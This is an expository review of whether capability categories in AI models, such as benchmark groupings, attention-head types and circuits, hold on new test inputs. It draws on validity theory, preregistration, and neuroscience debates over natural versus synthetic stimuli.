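# Do capability categories found on one set of test inputs hold on others?

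## What capability categories are and what it means for one to hold

Researchers sort what AI models do into categories, which they find by running a model on a particular set of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that one unit in the language model BERT responded most strongly, among questions from Quora, to those about the meaning of songs. When they ran the unchanged model on passages from Wikipedia, the same unit responded most strongly to historical events in sentences that opened with a date.

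A capability category is a group of model behaviours, tests or internal components that researchers put together because they seem to reflect the same ability or do the same job. Anyone who relies on a category for inputs other than those used to find it, such as a regulator reading a safety score, assumes that it still holds for the new inputs.

The most familiar categories are groups of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and its makers usually name the ability it should measure, such as reasoning or reading comprehension. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56 benchmarks by stated purpose into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer scheme of 14 domains of ability with 91 subskills.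 That scheme comes from the literature on human cognition, not from patterns in models' scores, so it is a set of hypotheses about models.

Safety researchers also use categories that sort behaviour, such as deception, refusal, and situational awareness, which means a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats such properties as constructs, the word psychologists use for things that tests give evidence of but that nobody observes directly.

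Categories of internal components come from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its output. They include types of attention head, circuits and features. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.

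### Models, interventions and inputs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at one position, taken together, as the model's running state for that token. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token.

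Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, never from later ones. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. Some patterns are regular enough to have names, and *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) briefly defines the best-known. Previous-token heads draw mostly on the token just before the current one. Duplicate-token heads draw on earlier copies of the current token. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, they find the earlier A and copy the B that followed it.

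A researcher can record what a head draws on, or can interfere with it and see what changes. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output. For example, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, set a head's output to zero at every token position and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output stays at "Rome", other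 activations carried the difference.

The evaluation distribution is the population from which a tester draws the test inputs. Natural inputs come from people or ordinary use, such as web pages, photographs or real conversations. Synthetic inputs are ones that somebody made for the test, by random sampling, with another model, or with a template, which is a fixed sentence frame with slots for different words ("The ___ is in"). Quirke's arithmetic and date prompts are synthetic. By contrast, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, ran models on ten English stories of about a thousand words each.

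### Five claims

"The category holds on new inputs" can mean at least five things. The table gives each a short name, with an invented example.

| Claim | Small example | Result that refutes it | Why it can be true while another claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping: the same groups reappear | Scores on ten tests split into a "maths" group and a "reading" group, and fresh questions give the same split | Fresh questions give one group, or four | Both groups can reappear while several tests switch sides, so membership fails |
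| Membership: the same members fall in each group | The five heads that pick out repeated tokens in random sequences also do so in news articles | News articles select mostly other heads, beyond what a new random sample would cause | A unit can land in the same group every time while the group's name describes only the first dataset, so the label fails |
| Label: the same description fits | A unit named "French" responds to French novels as well as to French web pages | The unit stays silent on the novels, or responds just as strongly to Spanish | A unit can track French everywhere although the model never uses its output, so causal role fails |
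| Causal role: the members do the same work | Ablating five heads ruins copying in random sequences and in news articles alike | In news articles the ablation harms copying no more than ablating five random heads | Heads can do the same work while other components decide the final answer, so prediction fails |
| Prediction: the category forecasts results on new inputs | A model's score on the "maths" group forecasts its mark in an unseen maths exam | The forecast does no better than one from the model's average over all tests | A test can forecast exam marks because both depend on general ability, although it does not measure maths, so the label fails |

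Only one of the five strictly implies another: complete agreement on membership implies agreement on grouping, because if every item is grouped with the same items as before, the groups are the same. The other relations depend on how the researcher defined the category. If an "induction head" is defined as a head whose ablation makes the model worse at continuing repeated text, membership and causal role are the same test, but if it is defined by its attention pattern, they are separate tests, and a result on one doesn't settle the other.

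Statistical methods such as factor analysis address claims about grouping, which can be modest. Trott's study illustrates this, although it varies the model rather than the inputs. He took four sizes of the Pythia language models, with nine random seeds each (the same architecture and data, different starting numbers), and looked for attention heads that draw mainly on the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network were much less regular. Trott treats shared function as the minimum standard for calling two components in different models "the same". He treats position, timing in training, relations to other components and location in the space of weights as separate, additional ways they might correspond.

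When only the inputs change, it makes sense to ask whether a category keeps the same members, because head 5 of layer 3 is the same head whether the model processes random tokens or a novel. This stricter test makes little sense between two training seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports such a test on a copying task. The researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating them on a single example, kept the top 16, and repeated this with other examples. For most of the models, the lists shared far more heads than random lists would. All the examples came from one task, however, so the result shows how stable membership is across samples from one distribution, which is a baseline for judging a change of distribution. The cutoff of 16 is also a convention, so a head that slips from sixteenth place to seventeenth leaves the category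 without any change in what it does.

Labels fail in a different way, because the measurement can look fine. Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models rank on different benchmarks and found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore reproduce a BBQ score exactly and still misinterpret it. This matters in practice because they also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

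A group of tests can also predict well under the wrong label. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers whose readings come from machine-learned models. Both pass the usual checks of predictive accuracy, yet they disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. In physics, this counts as a failure of measurement, which puts in doubt whether either device measures temperature. The same argument applies to a group of tests called "reasoning". If the group forecasts some later score well, that is evidence of its predictive value, but it doesn't support the label until other explanations of the forecast have been ruled out.

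Interpretability researchers' most precise tools are for testing claims about causal role, and the evidence on whether these claims hold across inputs is mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a circuit of four induction heads in the language model OLMoE that its method found on synthetic input, and the heads played the role this suggested on ordinary web text too. At positions in the web text where a repetition allowed the model to copy the next token, ablating the four heads damaged the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers.

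Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters on five families of simple computation. In Qwen, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on clock-time arithmetic by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), cutting the probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats. Simple classifiers could identify a prompt's family from the heads' activations. After ablating the leading head, Quirke restored its normal activation over the prompt, which reversed 82% of the damage. Many researchers would call the head a time-arithmetic head on this evidence.

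Quirke then moved that head's activation from a prompt asking for addition into a matched prompt asking for subtraction. If the activation had carried "add", the model should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt that involved no change of operation. The activation therefore transferred something broad about the context. Roughly eight of fifteen combinations of model and family received this test in full, and no head passed it in any of them. Quirke notes that his method did recover some transferable states of other kinds, and that the failures do not prove that such states are missing from components he did not test. Still, the case shows that "causal role" covers several separate findings of unequal strength: that a component is necessary, that its contents are readable, that restoring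 it undoes the effect of removing it, and that it carries a computation into another prompt. Anyone who says that a role holds on new inputs should say which of these findings carried over.

### Why a score supports a claim only with further assumptions

Psychologists long ago met the same difficulty with intelligence tests and school examinations, and they developed validity theory to address it. The theory explains why one of the five claims can hold while another fails. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) treats a capability such as language understanding as an unobservable construct, and test items as ways to elicit behaviour that counts as evidence about it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an earlier philosophical definition, under which a system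 has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This definition covers an open-ended range of attempts, while a score records a few hundred of them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the structure of the argument as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. The scores do not yield the inference without A. On this account a benchmark is never valid or invalid as such; validity belongs to a particular inference, and the assumptions grow with its ambition.

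The least ambitious inference, which they call generalization, runs from the error on the test items to the error one should expect on further items from the same distribution:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i) \quad\text{as an estimate of}\quad R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Here f is the model, D<sub>e</sub> the evaluation data, x<sub>i</sub> an input with correct answer y<sub>i</sub>, and ℓ a function that scores the mistake. The inference is sound if the evaluation data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. None of these conditions concerns any other distribution. Extending the result to other datasets is a further inference, called extrapolation, and it needs evidence that performance is stable across related problems and ways of scoring. Drawing a conclusion about the ability itself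 is another step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization. It requires that the test problem captures what is essential to the task, that the data represent the task's whole range, and that the scoring rule rewards actual success.

Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019 by the original procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Later work with other image collections also found large drops in score and a stable ranking. So the inference that a model will make about 5% errors on photographs fails under a small change of inputs, while the inference that one model classifies photographs better than another holds under quite large changes. In the table's terms, prediction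 holds for the ranking but not for the error rate, so a test of prediction has to name the quantity being predicted.

The conceptual step has separate problems even here. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matched the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would get full marks. Testing on more new photographs would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the scoring.

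Testing the abilities of language models requires stronger assumptions. Following the educational theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of the ability, including how it relates to other abilities, and for test items that sample the behaviour the theory links to the ability. A test can go wrong by leaving out part of the ability or by letting something irrelevant affect the score. The second fault is hard to spot because the irrelevant factor may raise or lower scores. For example, a test of legal reasoning in long documents would also reward a good memory for long texts, and a model might fail it only because its memory is poor.

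Types of misbehaviour are harder to validate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examines whether tests reflect the structure of the property, agree with other tests of it, separate it from neighbouring properties, and cover all of it. It leaves out criterion validity, the comparison with an accepted gold standard, because no such standard exists for these properties. Nearly all the available evidence is therefore agreement between tests, which will also occur when the tests share a fault.

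### Fixing the population and the pass mark beforehand

The tester controls two of the assumptions, the population of inputs the claim applies to and the result that counts as success, and either can change the verdict.

The choice of population matters even within one benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. In NIST's analysis of 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model counts as better can depend on which accuracy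 the evaluator wants to measure.

For internal components, the choice of test inputs can determine whether a category appears to hold. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scores each attention head by how far its behaviour in context departs from its average behaviour. On natural text, certain heads that respond to repetition scored in the bottom third of the network, but on repeated text four of them showed the largest increases of any head. Natural text rarely contains the repetition that activates these heads, so a researcher who tested the category on all web text would conclude that it no longer held. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measured its heads only where a repetition was present, and found that the category held. Both choices are defensible, but the first tests how much these heads matter in ordinary text and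 the second tests what they do when text repeats. A tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can therefore reach either conclusion.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much results can vary with a researcher's choice of set-up. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. She used 2,430 set-ups, combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher might reasonably have chosen any of them. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, a reverse effect, to above one. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring or none, and support either finding with several models from different companies.

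Her remedy is preregistration, a public commitment to hypotheses, inputs and analysis before the data exist. The commitment includes a decision rule, such as a minimum effect size, because a researcher who chose the threshold afterwards could always set it just below the result. Pilot work is still legitimate if the researcher discloses it. Staged designs are also legitimate if the researcher sets the rule first, for example to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and to switch to the harder items if it exceeds 90%. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to state what they exclude. The reporting standard in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a verifiable plan written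 before the test is built.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the danger, because nothing slows a search for the set-up that works. A harder objection is that a researcher can search first and register afterwards, and disclosure rules help only if the researcher is honest. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard. The researchers ran their pilot on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that came out later, so nobody could have secretly tried the analysis on those models before registering. The same method should work for inputs. A researcher could fix the category and the protocol today, then test on web pages or conversations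 that people write next month.

Such a commitment can be short for a category of heads. Suppose someone finds four induction heads using random tokens and believes they do the same thing in ordinary prose. They would register a claim about causal role, and define the population as positions in English web pages, from a stated source and period, where the current token appeared earlier on the page and was followed by the same next token. The claim would pass if ablating the four heads lowered the log-probability of the correct token at least three times as much as ablating four random heads from the same layers. The factor of three is a judgement, and someone who wants to switch off copying in a deployed product would need a higher number than someone who wants to know whether "induction heads" is the right name.

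If the test fails, the researcher may narrow the claim. This is the last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, and they did it with ImageNet when they gave up absolute scores and kept rankings. But they also require the researcher to validate the narrower inference. For example, heads that fail on web pages in general may well have passed on the pages of computer code. "These heads do induction in code" is then a new hypothesis, which has to be tested on different pages of code.

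## Choosing the second set of inputs: natural, templated, random or model-written

After registering a claim, a tester still has to obtain inputs, and can try only a small fraction of the possible ones. A screen of ten by ten pixels with ten shades of grey can show $10^{100}$ different pictures (*Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. How the tester selects the second set determines which explanations of the result remain possible.

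The main danger is a confound, a property that changes along with the one the tester cares about. Suppose a category found on short templated sentences fails on news articles. The articles are more realistic, but they are also longer and use rarer words, and any of these differences could explain the failure. The four usual sources of inputs differ in how well they let the tester avoid confounds.

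| Kind of input | Control over confounds | Coverage | Realism | Cost | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Weak: length, topic and vocabulary vary together | Wide, but rare cases seldom turn up | High, if the source fits the claim | Cheap to collect, expensive to label | High risk |
| Templated | Strong: the tester can change one slot at a time | Many sentences, few structures | Low, with some odd sentences | Low once an expert has written the frames | Most sentences are new, but models may have trained on published test sets |
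| Random | Strongest: chance breaks the links between properties | Wide in combinations, but without grammar or meaning | None | Almost nothing | Practically none |
| Model-written | Middling: the prompt sets the topic, but the writing model's habits come too | Tends towards the typical | Looks high | Low to write, higher to check | The text is new, but language models give it unusually high probability |

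Random inputs are the least realistic, but they are useful for tasks such as finding induction heads with repeated strings of random tokens. The model can't have learned such a string in training, so a head that helps predict how it continues must be using the repetition.

Overlap with training text is hard to avoid with natural inputs, because a model may have seen the web pages used to test it. Researchers can instead use pages written after the model's training ended, but these also differ from older pages in topic and vocabulary. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, count this confound among the reasons researchers turned to synthetic text.

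### Simple and complex cells

Neuroscientists have faced the same choice for decades, with categories of cells that resemble types of attention head. Each cell in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, responds to a small patch of the visual field. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel divided these cells into simple and complex cells. A simple cell has separate zones for light and dark, so its response depends on exactly where in the patch an edge falls. A complex cell responds to an edge of the right orientation almost anywhere in its patch.

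Researchers usually distinguish simple cells from complex cells with a drifting grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes that moves steadily across the screen. A simple cell fires in bursts as the stripes pass, while a complex cell fires more evenly. Researchers divide the size of the fluctuation in firing by the average firing rate and normally call the cell simple if the ratio is above one.

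Gratings are synthetic, and animals rarely meet anything like them. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, compared how such cells respond to natural and to random images, recording from 36 complex and 14 simple cells in anaesthetised cats. They first showed each cell natural images and worked out from its responses which pattern it preferred. Then they built a random image to go with each natural one. The two had the same overall contrast and contained the cell's preferred pattern at the same strength, but the random image had no other structure. For each cell and each set of images they fitted the curve

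$$r = r_0 + \beta x^2,$$

where $r$ is the cell's response, $x$ is the strength of the preferred pattern in the image, $r_0$ is a baseline, and $\beta$ measures how sensitive the cell is to its pattern.

Felsen and colleagues ran this comparison on 14 of the complex cells, which had 24 preferred patterns between them, and $\beta$ was clearly higher for natural images (p < 0.0001). In the 14 simple cells there was no significant difference (p > 0.55). The team had separated simple from complex cells at a ratio of 0.6, and the result did not change when they repeated the analysis with the customary cutoff of one, which moved five cells from simple to complex.

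The two classes still differ on photographs, but the standard account of complex cells holds up less well. Under that account, a cell's response depends only on how strongly its preferred patterns are present, so two images matched on that strength should produce the same response, but they did not. A researcher who measured a complex cell's response curve with random images and used it to predict the cell's response to photographs would underestimate that response.

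The team also found that phase was the property responsible, according to *Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes* (2005), a synopsis the journal published alongside the study. An image's power spectrum records how much contrast it has at each scale, and its phase spectrum records how the components at different scales line up, which creates edges. Felsen and colleagues made one set of images with natural power and random phase, and another with random power and natural phase. Complex cells were most sensitive to their patterns in the images with natural phase.

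A complex cell can also start to look like a simple one without natural images. Yunzab, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1*, used only gratings and varied their contrast. They recorded from inside cells in anaesthetised mice, testing 20 cells with drifting gratings and 21 with gratings whose light and dark stripes kept swapping places. The ratio for simple cells stayed above the dividing line of one at both 16% and 64% contrast. Complex cells became more sensitive to the position of the stripes as contrast fell, and the average ratio computed from the voltage inside the cells rose from 0.62 at high contrast to 1.09 at low contrast.

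The change appeared in the voltage, so it could not come only from the threshold at which a cell fires. Yunzab and colleagues favour the explanation that neighbouring cells amplify one another's signals, making each cell insensitive to position, and that this amplification weakens when the stimulus is faint. If they are right, a cell is complex only when the input is strong enough.

The division between the classes held when the inputs changed from random images to photographs, but blurred when the contrast of one kind of synthetic stimulus changed. For a tester, it therefore matters less whether the new inputs are natural than which of their properties have changed. Felsen and colleagues needed to match contrast so carefully because a difference in contrast alone might have changed how the complex cells behaved.

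### The dispute over artificial stimuli

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays. In one, *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital. Most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple stimuli, and Felsen and Dan doubted that such experiments were enough to explain the tasks an animal performs in life.

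Rust and Movshon (2005) defended the use of bars, gratings and random patterns as stimuli in *In praise of artifice*. Their main argument is that the parts of a photograph are correlated in complicated ways, so when a cell responds to a photograph, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether it responded to a given pattern or to something that usually appears with that pattern. Statistical corrections exist, but they require assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Random patterns avoid the problem because their parts are uncorrelated by design.

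By 2005 researchers had added five elements to the models of twenty years earlier, such as mechanisms that adjust a cell's response to the overall brightness or contrast. Rust and Movshon also argued that all five were discovered with synthetic stimuli rather than natural ones. The older models most likely predicted responses to photographs badly because they lacked these elements, so the failure was not evidence of undiscovered mechanisms.

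Rust and Movshon accepted photographs for exploring brain areas about which little is known, and they regarded predicting responses to natural scenes as the final standard for any model. But they denied that researchers could use photographs to explain why a model fails. A researcher whose model fails on natural scenes has to go back to designed stimuli to find what the model is missing.

The two sides agreed on the final standard. Dan and Rust both co-wrote *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which set the goal as predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including those seen in nature. The argument has continued, but *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* also finds that both sides want to learn how a system behaves over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms.

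Some of the practical objections to natural stimuli are weaker for AI models. An experimenter can record only a limited number of responses from a living cell, but a researcher can run a language model on millions of sentences. Attribution is just as hard, because even with a million web pages, a researcher can't tell whether length, topic or style matters if all three vary together.

One option is to make artificial stimuli more like natural ones along a single measurable dimension. In *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025) showed moving textures to mice and varied the range of edge orientations from 5 degrees to the 45 degrees typical of natural scenes. The widest range activated 2.2 times as many cells in the visual cortex as the narrowest. Widening the range of spatial frequencies, meaning the mixture of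 coarse and fine detail, did not significantly increase the number of active cells. Both ranges vary together in photographs, so using photographs would have made it hard to separate their effects.

There is also evidence that categories from artificial stimuli can carry over to natural ones. Researchers sort the cells that carry signals out of the eye by their responses to flashes, moving bars and similar probes, and critics have wondered what these types have to do with natural vision. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a neural network trained only on such cells' responses to natural movies. When shown the artificial probes, the network reproduced the response features that define the types. This evidence is indirect because the probes were shown to a model of the cells, but it suggests that the features behind the types also matter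 when the eye sees ordinary scenes.

### Sentences from templates

A similar dispute exists in research on language models. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one respect that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The sets fall into twelve categories, such as subject-verb agreement, and a model's score in a category is meant to show what it knows about that part of grammar.

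The researchers wrote a template for each set and had a program fill it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. They used templates because natural text contains too few ungrammatical sentences and because templates let the tester isolate one grammatical contrast repeatedly. Some earlier researchers had made pairs by changing verbs in Wikipedia sentences, but that works only for agreement. Others had passed sentences through machine translation and back, but that gives no control over which errors appear.

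Templates also produce strange sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argued that the two sentences in a pair are equally strange, so the grammatical contrast still explains any difference in the probabilities a model assigns them. They also collected 6,700 human judgements, and the majority of raters agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, objected that a thousand sentences from one template all have essentially the same structure. In four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" gives the right answer without any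 knowledge of grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote similar simple rules for all 67 sets, based on the order or presence of particular words. The rules averaged 84.35% and solved 14 sets perfectly.

They also disputed the defence of strange sentences, arguing that an implausible meaning may interact with the grammatical contrast and so not cancel out. They cited experiments in which implausibility may have influenced human judgements even when people only had to choose between two sentences.

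One proposed alternative is to use sentences that linguists constructed for a journal and a textbook. This collection, LI-Adger, has 519 sentence types, each with eight plausible sentences that share a structure but use different words. A judge who responds to structure should therefore rate the eight similarly. Within a type, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' ratings varied by at least 0.451. The models' variation seemed to grow with the amount of training data. These models were small by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because it shows whether a model's judgement depends on the structure or on particular words.

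As its authors acknowledge, the criticism does not settle whether a model actually uses a rule that solves the test. A model might score 95% on the agreement sets because it has learned grammar, or because it has learned to look for the first noun. Generating more sentences from the template cannot distinguish these explanations. If a tester draws a second set from the same template, the category will hold, but this shows only that it holds for new words.

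### When natural text is the wrong choice

Natural text can mislead when it differs from the text a model handles in use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested translation systems for errors that the systems almost never make, such as replacing a specific German noun with "Ding" ("thing"). They swapped a noun for "Ding" in human translations and checked which version had the higher probability under the system. A set of compressed systems, trained to imitate larger ones, gave the correct version the higher probability only 94.7% of the time, which wrongly suggested that they sometimes use vague language of this kind.

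The cause was the human translations. A translation system in use builds on the words it has already produced, and human sentences are often unlike them. Vamvas and Sennrich measured the gap for a set of $n$ test sentences as

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(\hat{Y}_i) - \max\left(s(Y_i^{\text{correct}}),\, s(Y_i^{\text{wrong}})\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the average log-probability per token that the system gives a translation, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the system's own translation, and the other two are the right and wrong versions in the test. For the compressed systems, the gap was 2.5 with human translations. When the researchers rebuilt the test from translations by commercial systems, the gap fell to 0.7 and accuracy on the "Ding" test rose to 98.7%. Errors that such systems do make, such as omitting clauses, did not disappear in the same way. The larger systems scored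 87.7% on a test for omitted clauses even with machine translations.

Machine-written sentences were therefore closer than human ones to the right population for testing claims about what a translation system writes. Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human sentences for testing how well a system handles unlikely text, which matters when a person edits a translation as the system writes it.

Natural text also has gaps in coverage. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compared their answers with the probabilities from nine language models. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's answers, although they ranged from simple tables of word sequences to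 transformers. Almost any model could tell which sentence was more likely. The researchers then searched the Reddit sentences for pairs on which two models disagreed, and on these the models differed clearly. The differences grew when the researchers altered sentences word by word to make the models disagree.

Selected or constructed inputs showed that the nine models do not belong in one category, although a random sample of ordinary text would have suggested that they do. Because those inputs come from the kinds of text where models fail, they cannot show how often a model fails on ordinary text.

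### Tests that models write

Language models can now cheaply produce test inputs that read like natural ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) measures how such inputs fall short of human-written ones. It uses GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two reading tests written by people, CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Both tests ask questions about Wikipedia passages and include small edits to a passage or question to check whether a model has understood it.

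Getting usable questions took several rounds of rewriting the prompts and filtering the results. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and model-written versions without knowing which was which, and often preferred the model-written ones. The human-written versions seemed to follow the guidelines less strictly and show more individual style.

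The researchers kept the valid items, collected answers from people, and ran five language models on both versions. On DROP, every model scored between 17 and 24 points higher on the machine-written questions, and the order of the models stayed the same. On CondaQA, the order changed. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human questions (69.8%) and the highest on the machine-written ones (84.1%). On a stricter measure, which gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and all its edits, Llama-3.3-70B was the best of the five on the human version and the worst on the machine-written one. Judging by the percentages, this measure seems to have used only about 44 questions in each version, so some of the change in order may be noise. The rise in scores on DROP is too large and too uniform to be noise.

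The model-written questions were valid but demanded less of the ability being tested, so a reviewer who checked only whether they followed the rules would approve them without noticing the difference. Gill and colleagues suspect the cause is regular patterns or a lack of creativity in the model's questions. One sign of this is that the human-written CondaQA questions were much longer.

Model-written text also has a property that no reader would notice. Naseh and Mireshghallah studied methods for telling whether a text was part of a model's training data. Most of these methods rely on the model's loss, a measure of how improbable each token is under the model, because loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. They scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5.

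The basic loss method scored 0.66 on the model GPT-Neo when the outside texts were human-written and came from Wikipedia. When the researchers replaced those texts with continuations that Llama 3.1 had written from their first 30 tokens, the score fell to 0.20. With continuations by GPT-3.5, it was 0.39. Both scores are worse than guessing, which scores 0.5, because the method misclassified the machine-written text as training data. Language models choose probable words, so even a model with a different design and training gives their text a high probability. One method that also measures how well a text compresses stayed above 0.5.

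Naseh and Mireshghallah warn that the same fault may affect any evaluation that relies on signals such as loss. That includes much of the work on internal components, where researchers ablate a head and measure the rise in loss. If a head appears to matter less on model-written prompts, this may be because the text is easy to predict. Probes trained on synthetic text may have a similar problem.

### One synthetic test that worked and one that did not

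*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated drone images can help a buyer choose between vision models. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.) In the first case, the task was to find debris on roads. The researchers had 76 real photographs and made 200 synthetic ones by using an image generator to add debris to real frames from drone video. People then checked each picture and marked the objects in it.

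The score was F1, which rises when a model finds more of the objects and falls when it reports objects that are not there.

| Model | F1, real images | F1, synthetic images | False reports per image, real | False reports per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
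| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four models did worse on the synthetic images, but their order did not change. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set. The order of the other three was less certain. When the researchers cut the synthetic set to 76 images at random, the full order matched the real one in only 71% of trials. Rex-Omni correctly detected about as many objects per synthetic image as per real image, but reported over five times as many false ones. The synthetic images would therefore have identified the best model but given a badly wrong estimate of how often a drone would raise a false alarm.

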